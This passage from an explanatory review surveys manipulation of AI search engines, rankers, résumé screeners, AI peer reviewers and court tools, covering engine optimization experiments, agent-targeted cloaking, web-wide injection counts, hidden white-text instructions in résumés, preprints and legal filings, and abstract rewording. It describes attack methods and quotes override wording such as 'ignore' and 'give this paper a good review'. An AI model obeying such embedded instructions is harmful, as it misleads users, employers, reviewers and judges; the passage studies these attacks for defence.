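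Nestaas and colleagues then varied how many of four competing sellers used an attack. Each seller did better by attacking than by staying honest, whatever the others did. But when several attacked, they all received fewer recommendations than if nobody had, and Claude 3 Opus often gave no recommendation. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. An ordinary search engine differs in that it always has to put some page first, even if every page is stuffed with keywords.

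The main experiments guaranteed retrieval by telling the AI search engine which website to search. A real attacker would first need to get the page into the search results.

### Old spam in new search engines

Chen and colleagues tested whether existing search spam could reach AI-generated answers. They collected 1,000 spam pages that Google had listed among its top 50 results for particular queries. The sample included 200 pages for each of five techniques: keyword stuffing, link farms, cloaking, redirection from reputable sites, and mixing legitimate text with illicit promotion. The researchers entered each query three times into nine AI search engines.

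On average, 99.78% of the spam attempts failed. In 15.7% of cases the system never searched the web. When it did search, the spam page was missing from the results 98.2% of the time, and the model dropped 85.2% of the spam pages that did appear. Keyword stuffing never succeeded. The most successful method was mixing promotion into legitimate text, which resembles the weaving that spammers had used against older search engines.

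These figures probably overstate how well AI search engines recognise spam. ChatGPT ran no search for 75.8% of the queries, but in more than two thirds of those cases this was because it mistook the query for a statement. Every page in the collection had succeeded on Google for one exact query. When the researchers entered rewritten versions of the queries into Google, 98% did not bring up the original spam page. An honest page tuned to one phrase might also disappear when the wording or the search index changes, so a spam page's disappearance does not show that a search engine identified it as spam.

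The researchers then designed spam for AI search engines. They built 450 test sites in nine groups of 50, with each site promoting a different brand of the same kind of product, and asked the engines for recommendations from among them. In one group, they filled the pages with guesses at how the system would rewrite a user's question, a form of keyword stuffing that uses predicted queries instead of the user's own words. In another, they only halved the average paragraph length.

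If the changes had made no difference, each group would have received about 11% of the retrieved results. On Perplexity, pages with guessed queries received 20% and pages with short paragraphs 28%, compared with 7% for unmodified pages. On GPT Researcher, an open-source system, pages with short paragraphs received 65%. Shortening paragraphs deceives nobody, and readers may welcome it, but it has nothing to do with which product is best. As in the experiments by Nestaas and colleagues, the request limited the search to the researchers' own sites, so the tests compare similar pages with each other and don't show whether any of them could outrank the rest of the web.

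### Off-topic text that keeps a high score

In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) looked separately at the components that select passages for the model. A retriever turns queries and passages into lists of numbers and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. A reranker then scores the closest matches more carefully. Some systems also use a language model as a relevance judge, and in this experiment it scored each passage from 0 to 3.

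Keyword stuffing still works on some modern retrievers, but it hardly works on a language model that reads the passage. One attack put the query at the start of a passage of randomly chosen words. With the query repeated three times, the widely used retriever BGE-base ranked the passage first in its entire collection in 43.5% of attempts, and in the top five in 74.6%. Rerankers were similarly vulnerable. GPT-4o, used as a relevance judge, never scored such a passage 2 or higher.

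The second attack did the reverse, adding a random sentence about something else to a passage that answered the query. When the sentence came first, GPT-4o gave 53.2% of these passages the top score and 97.9% at least a 2. Adding a second random sentence raised both figures slightly. When GPT-4o had written the original passage itself, at about 200 words, it gave every altered version the top score.

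A high score is partly defensible, because a passage that answers the question still answers it after an irrelevant sentence is added. But the added sentence can be an advertisement, a false claim or an instruction for the next model, and it appears at the top of the results along with the useful text. When the added sentences were of equal length, GPT-4o gave the top score to 41.4% of passages containing a potentially hateful sentence and 63.1% of passages containing a random one.

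Tamber and Lin also trained classifiers to find the altered passages. One, trained on passages with random sentences added, missed less than 1% of such passages in most collections, but 8.9% in a collection of COVID-19 research. Another differed only in that the sentences added to its training passages were potentially hateful. It missed about a quarter of the passages with random sentences in the main test sets and wrongly flagged 12.6% of unaltered passages from informal discussions about finance.

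### Comparing the attacks

Researchers had tested most of these methods with different data, models and measures. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, put 15 of them through the same test. (Aggarwal and colleagues had used the same name for their collection of queries, but the two are unrelated.) The model reads up to ten product or document descriptions and puts them in order. The attacker may change only one description. To allow for models' tendency to favour certain positions in a list, the researchers shuffled the list ten times and used the median rank. They repeated this for 729 targets and measured

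gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1)

A move from last place to first scores 1, and no movement scores 0. In a list of ten, a gain of 0.1 is about one place.

Some attacks used the ranking model's internal parameters to calculate a string of words that should raise an item's rank. Others had a language model rewrite the item's description in a certain style, without access to the ranking model. A method called tree search used an attacking model to propose additions, tested each on the ranking model, and developed the most successful ones further. The researchers then tried to detect the altered text with two filters, a list of promotional words and phrases and a language model asked whether the text was meant to influence a ranking. They set the language-model filter so that it wrongly flagged 6% of the original descriptions.

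| Method | Average gain | Targets it moved to first place | Edits the AI filter flagged | Gain left after both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank, calculated from the model's parameters | 0.031 | 10% | 100% | 0.000 |
| One request for persuasive text | 0.053 | 7% | 15% | 0.030 |
| Rewriting in an authoritative tone | 0.083 | 9% | 10% | 0.043 |
| Rewriting with added quotations | 0.105 | 15% | 76% | 0.007 |
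| Rewriting in all styles at once | 0.125 | 22% | 31% | 0.015 |
| Tree search, Llama as attacker | 0.179 | 24% | 60% | 0.054 |
| Tree search, Qwen as attacker | 0.177 | 22% | 22% | 0.081 |

The attackers with the most access did worst. Their strings worked with the instructions used to compute them, but the ranking model received different instructions. The strings were also easy to detect because they often read as gibberish. Tree search did best because it could test each addition on the actual system. Fluent rewriting came second and required no access, so any seller with a chatbot could do it.

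No single filter worked well against every kind of rewrite. The word list caught 74% of the combined rewrites, most of which the AI filter missed. The AI filter caught most of the rewrites with added statistics, but the word list caught only 19% of them. If 50 of 1,000 sellers used tree search with Llama, the AI filter would flag about 30 of them and 57 honest sellers, so most of the sellers it flagged would be honest. Search engines had the same problem with cloaking because it was rare. The false alarm rate also varied with the products. A threshold set to flag 5% of honest text in four collections flagged 43% of it in the fifth.

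The way an attack is tested can affect its measured success more than the choice of attack. Nimase and colleagues scored one set of texts with the original researchers' program and found an average gain of 0.25, but the same texts gained only 0.05 under the shared test. This is a reason for caution about *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which reports far greater success. The researchers took the last of ten Amazon search results and added text to its description, such as an argument in its favour or an invented customer review, which they revised according to how the model responded. The product reached first place in 80.3% of trials on average across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. Without the added text, the models mostly kept Amazon's order and the last product stayed near the bottom.

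Jin and colleagues used stronger models than the main one in GEO-BENCH and could revise each text repeatedly for the model that would judge it. They always started from last place, where a product has the most to gain. It isn't clear how much each difference contributed. By December 2026, the models in both experiments were more than a year old, so the exact rates may not hold for current AI search engines.

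### Embedded instructions on the open web

Laboratory attacks do not show how often website owners try the same thing. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. They checked the matches by hand or in groups and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387.

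Only about a tenth of these injections, 1,521, were meant to improve someone's reputation or promote a product. Many others were meant to make a model produce nonsense, stop it from reusing the page, or expose automated visitors. There were also fewer people responsible than injections. For example, two websites accounted for all 542 demands that a model cite the page as a source. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as comments in the code.

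The researchers tested the instructions by having 13 models summarise pages that contained them, in 5,200 trials. The highest success rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, which helps a model tell a comment from the main text, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The instructions were mostly crude and widely copied, whereas Nestaas and colleagues had written theirs for particular products. The search for known phrases would have missed subtler wording, so eight pages in a million is a minimum.

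### Pages that only an AI agent receives

A website owner can also show the manipulation only to AI agents. In *A Whole New World* (2025), Zychlinski proposed an attack in which a server recognises an agent by its browser fingerprint, the combination of technical details that a visitor's software reveals, and gives it a different page. This reverses the older kind of cloaking, because the person sees the harmless page or never visits the site. In October 2025 the security firm SPLX reported that this kind of cloaking had worked on Atlas, OpenAI's new browser.

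*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* measured how common such cloaking was in October 2026. The researchers started from the 10,000 most popular domains and could test 4,705 distinct sites. They requested each page three times as Chrome and once under each of 15 other identities, including the names that ChatGPT's and Claude's agents use. As in Wu and Davison's 2005 test, comparing the browser copies showed how much a page changed on its own. Without this precaution, 7.2% of sites appeared to treat two visits from the same browser differently.

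A visitor that identified itself as ChatGPT's agent received the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on 5%. Most alterations were harmless, and 2.9% of sites also altered their pages for a bot with an unknown name. The researchers read the suspicious passages by hand and found only four sites that showed AI agents, but not browsers, sponsored copy or text addressed to AI systems. Three of the four published documentation with notes for AI readers.

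The fourth was the news magazine TIME. According to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026), TIME began selling advertisements on 28 July 2026 on the machine-readable versions of its pages, which it serves to about 70 AI agents. Ally Bank was among the first buyers. Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, had fetched an ordinary article and found that crawlers got a stripped-down copy with advertisements that human visitors would not see. TIME labels the advertisements as sponsored, but a reader sees the label only if the model repeats it in its answer. Perplexity, which licenses TIME's articles, called the advertisements deceptive.

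Four sites in 4,705 is less than 0.1%, but this is not an estimate for the whole web. Popular sites have reputations to lose, and earlier studies found most cloaking in searches for products such as medicines. The researchers also could not send requests from AI companies' network addresses, so they could have missed cloakers that check those addresses, as the better cloaking packages did in 2016, and show the special page only to genuine agents. To check for this, they had Anthropic's own agent fetch 326 pages. It received 77% of the pages that had refused visitors who merely used its name, so most refusals seem to have been aimed at impostors.

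Some sites address AI systems openly. Of 6,648 working domains, 17% had a file called llms.txt, meant to guide language models around a site. On about 70 sites, this file also included instructions on how to describe the company, which of its pages to prefer or which of its products to recommend. Across six models, such an instruction raised the share of answers that followed it by 6.9 percentage points. Warning the models that the text was untrusted only reduced the increase to 6.7 points. Anyone can read these files, so a test for cloaking would not flag them.

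### Google extends its spam rules

On 15 May 2026 Google added a phrase to the first lines of its spam policies, so that spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as well as attempts to rank pages highly. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes this as a clarification of the existing rules. AI Mode is Google's conversational search. Sites that break the rules face the usual penalties.

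The rules apply only to Google Search, so Google cannot penalise a page for its effect on ChatGPT's answers. They also do not fit every practice described above. Google defines cloaking as showing users and search engines different content to manipulate rankings and mislead users. TIME gives Google's search crawler the ordinary page without the advertisements for agents, so those advertisements don't appear to be cloaking in Google's sense.

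Google also updated its automatic spam detection more often. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, counts four spam updates between March and early October 2026, with the interval between updates falling to 37 days. On 1 October, Google added that it was "critical" for publishers to check AI-generated content by hand for accuracy before publishing it. Without that check, an error on such a page can appear in an AI Overview as a fact.

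Later that month Google expanded its advice on user-generated spam. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the advice now names tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps. Google recommends that these tools keep pages out of search by default if users only meant to share them through a link. It also recommends watching for sudden increases in new public pages, or for a few users who create a large share of them.

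The old problem of comment spam extends to AI tools, where one person can create thousands of pages on somebody else's domain. AI search engines may make such domains more attractive to spammers. Chen and colleagues found that the share of links going to high-ranking domains was nearly 50% higher for ChatGPT than for Google. They warned that this preference keeps out much ordinary spam but rewards anyone who can place text on a reputable site.

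*Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper to show why the new rule is hard to enforce at the source. The experiments above suggest some reasons. The text that changes an answer may be fluent, visible and similar to honest marketing. It may also be on a third party's site, so a penalty could hit someone who had no part in the scheme. A model combines several pages into one answer, which makes it hard to tell which page caused a recommendation. Nestaas and colleagues concluded that search engines may need new ways to trace a model's decision to individual texts.

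### Lists in which the author comes first

Many software companies publish articles with titles such as "the best accounting software" and rank their own product first, hoping that AI search engines will repeat the ranking. The search consultant Lily Ray examined Google's AI answers to 100 queries about business software and published the results on 4 October 2026. Rijo reports that answers citing such an article left its publisher out of their recommendations 83% of the time. Citations of these articles in Google's AI Overviews also fell by 38%.

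If these figures are typical, a company that writes such a list mostly helps its competitors, because the model uses the page as a source and recommends other products from it. But the 83% does not show that Google had detected the tactic. Some of the companies may have had weaker products, and there is no comparison with how often Google would have recommended them without a list. The figure also covers only answers that cited the page, in one industry and on one search engine.

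The 38% drop is hard to attribute to a particular cause for similar reasons. Google changed its ranking systems several times in 2026, and AI answers vary even without such changes. In a 45-day audit of four AI search engines, summarised by Martinez, the sources for the same query overlapped between runs by about the equivalent of five or six in ten. Runs on the same day differed about as much as runs on different days, so one check of 100 queries could give a noticeably different result from the next. Ray also has a commercial interest, since she advises companies whose rankings Google has lowered, and she published the figures in an essay predicting another large Google update soon.

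## From 2025: hidden instructions in papers, résumés and court filings

Job applicants began hiding keywords in their résumés at about the time website owners began hiding them on pages. In the 1990s, employers started using programs that searched résumés for the skills and experience each employer wanted and ranked applicants by what they found. According to Firsthand's *Why Sneaky Resume Tactics May No Longer Aid Job Hunters* (2009), some applicants responded by inserting keywords that people could not see. People call this white fonting, after the trick of adding keywords to a web page in white text on a white background.

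By 2009 better software had made some of these tricks less useful, but Fortune (2024) reported that applicants had taken up white fonting again to get past AI screening. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, chief innovation officer of the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, thought it worked but might account for only 10% or 15% of the difference between an accepted and a rejected résumé.

### From keywords to instructions

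Hidden keywords could make an applicant look qualified, but the applicant had to guess which words the employer wanted, and the screening program still applied the employer's criteria. A language model can also follow a hidden instruction about how to evaluate the résumé, so an applicant can try to change the criteria without knowing what they are.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, used three kinds of instruction. The first stated that a manager had already chosen the candidate and told the model to mark every requirement as met. The second claimed that the organisation had waived any missing qualifications. The third called the task a preliminary screening and told the model to accept related experience as sufficient, because somebody would check the gaps later. This third instruction does not specify a verdict, and a real recruiter might well give it. Search-engine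 spammers in 1997 had no equivalent, since a web page could not instruct AltaVista to apply its criteria less strictly.

In 2025, Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, found an instruction to ChatGPT at the bottom of an application for an engineering job. He noticed it only because he had turned all the text black. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) reports that the applicant, who did not get the job, had got the idea from TikTok and saw nothing wrong with it because recruiters were using AI too.

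### How many résumés contain hidden text

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. A program first searched for text that people would struggle to see, such as letters smaller than 4 points or almost the same colour as the page. A language model then classified each passage as either an attempt to influence screening or an accident, such as text left over from a template.

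The program flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.0%. The researchers call this a lower bound, because the program may have missed some hidden text. But they estimated from manual checks that only 86% of the flagged résumés were real cases, which would reduce the figure to about 0.9%.

Most applicants who hid text were still stuffing keywords. More than nine in ten of the flagged résumés had hidden lists of skills, invented work experience, or requirements copied word for word from a job advertisement, and no instructions to a model. The published percentages imply that such instructions appeared in roughly 140 résumés, or 7 in every 10,000.

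Zhang and colleagues suggest a reason for this. Screening software often sorts a résumé into fields such as skills and education before comparing it with the job. An instruction may get lost in this step, whereas a hidden skill may end up in the skills field.

Companies and surveys have produced very different figures.

| Source of the figure | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 83,277 résumés from a candidate-matching product, July 2024 to November 2025 | 1.19% with hidden text |
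| Zhang and colleagues | 113,405 résumés from employers' applicant-tracking systems, July 2019 to December 2025 | 0.91% with hidden text |
| Greenhouse, a hiring platform, quoted by The Star | Résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 | 1% with a trick |
| ManpowerGroup, quoted by The Star | Résumés it scanned with AI | About 10% with hidden text |
| Greenhouse's survey, reported by Fortune (2025) | Job seekers in the United States | 41% admit using prompt injections or hidden text |

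Max Leaming, who runs data science at ManpowerGroup, said that the company's 10% figure came from a new AI system and that the share across all the résumés it receives was probably in single digits (Dodds, 2025, *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?*).

The survey measures how many applicants have used hidden text, while the counts measure how many résumés contain it. A person who has used it once may also have sent dozens of ordinary résumés. If 41% of applicants used hidden text, 1% of all résumés contained it, and everyone applied equally often, those applicants would have used it in about one application in forty. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the question.

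It is not clear that the practice is spreading. In the data from applicant-tracking systems, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Duke University's summary of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, nevertheless describes the trend as accelerating quickly. In the candidate-matching data, the estimated number of such résumés kept growing, because the total number of résumés grew faster than the share fell.

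### What one added sentence does to a ranking

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether hidden text helped anyone get a job. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on the ranking of invented applicants. They gave a model a job description for an IT support specialist and ten résumés to rank, then added one sentence to a résumé and measured how many places that résumé rose. The sentence either praised the candidate or told the model to rank the candidate above everyone else.

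In one pool, all ten applicants had five years of experience. In the other, five had five years and five had ten.

| Applicant who adds the sentence | Model | Places gained with praise | Places gained with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any applicant in the equal pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Any applicant in the equal pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Less experienced, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
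| Less experienced, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| More experienced, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| More experienced, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The gains on DeepSeek are close to the largest possible. In a pool of ten, the average starting place is 5.5, so even an applicant who always came first would gain only 4.5 places on average. Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in experience weaken the manipulation, and that it occasionally lets a weaker applicant overtake a stronger one. This seems to understate the effect of instructions on DeepSeek. If the model normally ranked the five experienced applicants in the top five places, a less experienced one started in eighth place on average, and a gain of 6.5 places put that applicant between first and second.

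The advantage shrank as more applicants used the same sentence. On DeepSeek it was close to zero once about 80% of the equal pool used it. Nestaas and colleagues saw a similar pattern among competing sellers in their experiments. Real applicants use hidden text far less often than that. If 1% of résumés contain it, an applicant who uses it in a pool of ten will be the only one doing so 91% of the time.

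The experiment covers a single job and two models, one of them from 2024, and leaves out the later stages of hiring. The career strategist Julia Toothacre told Dodds that many recruiters she speaks with rely more on knockout questions, which hidden text cannot affect. Dodds adds that tracking software usually makes all text visible to the recruiter, and the recruiting consultant Mike Peditto could not think of a legitimate applicant-tracking system on which the trick would work. Leaming said that the trick's odds of working had been reasonable two years earlier but were now very slim, though he helps run a system that looks for hidden text. According to The Star, some instructions still got past ManpowerGroup's software, and one candidate hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a photograph.

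Some applicants say hidden prompts helped them. A psychology graduate told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that she got one interview from about 60 applications with her ordinary résumé. She then sent about 30 with hidden prompts, which led to six interviews, and she got a job. A difference that large is unlikely to be pure luck, but she sent the two sets at different times and perhaps to different kinds of employers. Journalists are also more likely to hear from people for whom the trick worked.

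Recruiters who find hidden text often reject the applicant, but this does little to deter someone who expects a rejection anyway. Peditto said that a good candidate who tries the trick has probably lost an interview, while a weak one might as well try it. A spammer with a disposable domain similarly has little to lose by being caught.

### Manuscripts with a message for the reviewer

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints. Lin searched for phrases typical of such instructions and found one more preprint. The instructions ranged from a simple demand for a positive review to a detailed framework for evaluating the paper. Hiding them is riskier for researchers than for most job applicants, because researchers' names stay attached to their papers.

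Such a search finds only wording that someone thought to look for, in versions that authors made public. Lin pointed out that authors could include the text while a paper was under review and remove it before publication. The 18 preprints therefore do not show how many submitted manuscripts contained hidden instructions.

One defence was that the hidden text was a trap for reviewers who gave confidential manuscripts to a chatbot instead of reading them. Lin rejected this because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. They would also have made poor traps, because honest reviewers write positive reviews too, so a positive review does not reveal who used a chatbot.

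A trap to identify such a reviewer would ask the model for something harmless but unlikely, such as an odd phrase that whoever checked the reviews would know in advance. A conference is better placed than an author to set this trap, because it controls the files reviewers download and does not benefit from a favourable review. The trap would still miss reviewers who rewrote the model's text, and it could catch someone who had only used a model to summarise the paper, which some conferences allow.

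### Rules for authors and reviewers

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rules at large machine-learning conferences. CVPR and ICLR treated a hidden prompt in a 2026 submission as collusion. CVPR also called it an ethics violation, for which it could reject a paper without review. ICML's 2026 rules went further and allowed it to reject the author's other submissions and those of co-authors.

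These penalties resemble Google's removal of a whole site for one bad page. They make cheating riskier for an author with several papers under review, and give co-authors a reason to check the file before submission. They can also punish people who did not know about the hidden text.

Conferences disagree more about what reviewers may do.

| Conference | Use of language models in reviewing |
|---|---|
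| NeurIPS 2025 | Reviewers could not share submissions with a model, but could use one for background or to polish their wording |
| CVPR 2026 | Reviewers could not use a model to write reviews |
| ICLR 2026 | Reviewers had to disclose any use and were responsible for the result |
| ICML 2026 | Authors and reviewers chose between a complete ban and limited use, and the conference matched them accordingly |
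| AAAI | The conference itself added AI-written reviews to the first stage |

At a conference that bans AI reviews, a hidden prompt can work only if a reviewer also breaks the rules. ICLR held both authors and reviewers accountable in such cases. Many reviewers use AI models. Pangram, which makes software to detect AI-written text, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI and 43% without any help from it. Such software makes mistakes, so these shares are approximate.

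### The retraction of November 2026

Taylor & Francis retracted a paper containing prompts for an AI reviewer because it breached the publisher's editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (19 November 2026). The paper had appeared in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. Its five authors, from Northeast Forestry University in China, confirmed that they had inserted the prompts, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

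Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who looks for misconduct in published research, found a prompt in another paper. He searched Google Scholar for typical injection phrases, opened a preprint from the results and searched the file for "Ignore". He found a tiny text box inside a figure, in exactly the same colour as the graph. The journal's version did not contain the box.

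Brown needed no special software, because a search engine had indexed text that people could not see. In his case, checking the journal's version would have found nothing, as Lin had warned. The retracted paper, however, still contained its prompt when the journal published it.

### How far a hidden prompt moves a review

A hidden prompt has to survive several steps before it can affect a score. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI-assisted reviewing, took papers that ICLR had rejected, added tiny white text at the end of each conclusion and recompiled the files. One of the AI review systems, LLM-Review, could process only a limited amount of text and usually cut off a paper before the conclusion, so the researchers had to put the manipulative text directly into its input. An instruction that an author had hidden in the same place would usually not have reached the system.

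The AI reviewers had also scored the unaltered papers above the borderline for acceptance, even though ICLR had rejected them. The researchers suggest that the authors had improved the papers after the rejection, and that authors tend to post only papers they consider strong. High scores have less room to rise, so an experiment on such papers may understate how much a prompt could help a bad one.

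*Publish to Perish* (2025) tested several kinds of prompt injection on commercial models, using a variety of reviewing prompts. Its main experiments used 26 papers, and some of the attacks were not very effective. An author cannot know which prompt a reviewer will use, so a success rate measured with one may not hold for another.

Authors can also target models that process images. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a benchmark, PaperGuard, in which changing only the figures altered the reviewers' overall scores. A text-only check would miss these changes.

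### Rewording the abstract

Li and colleagues left everything in a paper alone except the abstract, and hid nothing. They wanted to know whether an author could raise an AI reviewer's score by rewording this short summary, which made up about 3.5% of the text. They describe the author's task as a search. Let *f*(*x*) be the AI reviewer's score for a paper *x*, and *V*(*x*) the score that responsible human experts would agree on. The author looks for the version *x*′ with the highest *f*(*x*′) for which

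|*V*(*x*′) − *V*(*x*)| ≤ ε

where ε allows for the ordinary disagreement between human reviewers. The reworded paper should therefore impress the model more but be no better or worse to an expert.

The search ran for five rounds. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of the abstract, and an AI reviewer usually reviewed the paper six times with each version. The version with the best average score became the starting point for the next round if it beat the current one. For a ten-page paper, the 20 versions and about 120 reviews cost around $1 and took five minutes. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports that an earlier method for paraphrasing abstracts needed more than 2,000 model calls per paper.

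The researchers tried three ways of rewording. One preserved the meaning exactly, one produced a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and one exaggerated the paper's contribution. They counted a rewording as successful only if its eight reviews had a higher average score than eight reviews of the original, and a statistical test put the probability of such a difference arising by chance below 5%.

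| Papers | Rewording | AI reviewer | Successful | Average gain when successful, on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 rejected conference papers | Best of three | Gemini 3 Flash | About 38% | 1.31 |
| 80 rejected conference papers | Best of three | GPT 5.4 Mini | About 38% | 0.88 |
| 20 papers published in *Nature Communications* | New abstract from a summary | Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | 0.66 |
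| 20 papers published in *Nature Communications* | New abstract from a summary | GPT 5.4 Mini | 5% | 1.00 |

The gains of 1.31 and 0.88 are averages over the successful cases only. If the other 62% of papers did not change on average, the average gain across all papers was about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT. Each conference paper was also reworded in three ways, which gave it three chances to succeed by luck. Luck could account for successes in up to 15% of papers, so the 38% is well above that level, though some of the successes were probably luck. In the last row, 5% of 20 papers is one paper, which is what one would expect if rewording had no effect.

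The method worked best on papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected. It succeeded on more than half of these, with an average gain of at least 1.25 points, compared with fewer than 30% of borderline papers and a gain of about 0.75. Part of this difference may arise because a paper that happened to get unusually harsh reviews is likely to score higher the next time anyway. In one example, the rating rose from 3, a rejection, to 6, just above the threshold for acceptance.

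Better writing does not seem to explain the gains. The scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation, although the experiments and results were the same. On a measure of fluency, the most successful abstracts were slightly worse than the originals. However, Li and colleagues assumed that human experts would see the same merit in a paper with a new abstract. Wording can sway people too, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites research that found human reviewers sensitive to some of the same features as AI judges.

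Abstracts tuned for one reviewer also raised scores from other models and with other reviewing instructions, though less often. An author therefore doesn't need to know which model a journal uses. The two main reviewers were small, inexpensive models set to do little reasoning, and the results may not carry over to stronger ones. Spending more on the search can also help. For one paper on which the normal search had produced no significant gain, a search with about 17 times the budget added roughly another point.

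Changing more of the paper can produce larger effects. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* revised the presentation of whole papers without changing their scientific content, using AI reviewers' comments to guide each revision. Across three reviewer models, the method succeeded in 75.1% of cases and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes another experiment with a smaller gain, in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised scores by an average of 0.45 points.

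### Why rewording resembles optimization

Everyone who opens a reworded paper reads the same abstract, so there is no hidden second version to find, as there is with a cloaked page. Li and colleagues' method is closer to that of a search engine optimizer who changes a page's title, watches its ranking and keeps whatever helps. Website owners had to publish each change and wait for a crawler, while an author can test 20 abstracts privately before submitting one.

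This practice is spam under Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's definition of web spam, because it raises the score without making the paper more valuable. Under Perkins's test, the answer depends on which part of the work one looks at. Authors polished their abstracts long before AI reviewers existed, but nobody would pay for 120 machine reviews of a single abstract unless a machine might judge it.

Rules against hidden prompts do not cover this kind of rewording. A conference can forbid white text and point to the offending line, but a reworded abstract looks like ordinary editing. Many authors already ask a chatbot to improve their writing. An author who asks it to make the abstract more convincing to reviewers may, without intending to manipulate anything, do a little of what Li and colleagues did.

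### Hidden text in court

Judges, like journal editors, receive files from people who want a particular decision. In 2025 the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel warned that an AI tool summarising a brief reads the file's whole text layer, including text a person cannot see. *Prompt injection stories*, by Masnick and Moody, quotes his concern that one party could give the court's software guidance that the judge never sees.

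In 2026 a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for hiding instructions to its AI systems in a petition. According to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), the lawyers used white text to tell the systems to review the petition without challenging it, whatever other instructions they had received. The court treated this as an attempt to manipulate the systems.

A similar case followed in the Connecticut Superior Court. Matthew Elliott was suing New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, and the clerk had refused his request for a default, a ruling against a party that fails to respond. On 24 July 2026 Elliott filed a motion that contained instructions in tiny white text, repeated several times, for any AI model reviewing it to agree with the filing and help reverse the clerk's decision.

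Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. noticed unusual white space while reading the documents on paper, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026). A program that extracts text would likely have missed the gap. 404 Media quotes the court's observation that Elliott's other filings did not have this extra space.

Before punishing Elliott, the court ordered him to respond. EDRM's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that it wanted him to be heard before it decided what had happened. Google had given BMW and the small car site no such hearing before removing them. Elliott responded with a filing that contained more white text, this time nonsense, and on the morning of the hearing he filed a hidden greeting and a hidden link to a video.

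At the hearing he said he had been auditing the court's AI systems. Some of the court's orders consisted of the single word "denied", and he wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings. He described the later messages as a joke. The audit explanation resembles the claim that the prompts hidden in papers were traps, and it has the same weakness, because his text asked for a decision in his favour.

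On 6 August the judge ruled that hiding the instructions was incompatible with the good faith that Connecticut's court rules require of anyone who signs a filing. Bush and Gray believe this is the first American decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that the court revoked Elliott's right to file electronically. The penalty suits the offence because an AI system can't read white text in a paper filing.

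The instructions probably had no effect on the court, which does not use AI, according to the OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. But Elliott had addressed any model that read the document, which could include one used by the other side's lawyers, who receive the same files as the judge. Holland & Hart advise litigators to look for invisible text in filings and in the evidence that parties exchange before trial.

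## Which defences from search work for AI judges

Search engines compared what a crawler received with what a person saw, ranked pages by evidence the page's owner had not written, trained classifiers to recognise spam, and ignored the parts of a page that spammers had made unreliable. Researchers have tried versions of all four defences on AI judges.

### Comparing the text with the page

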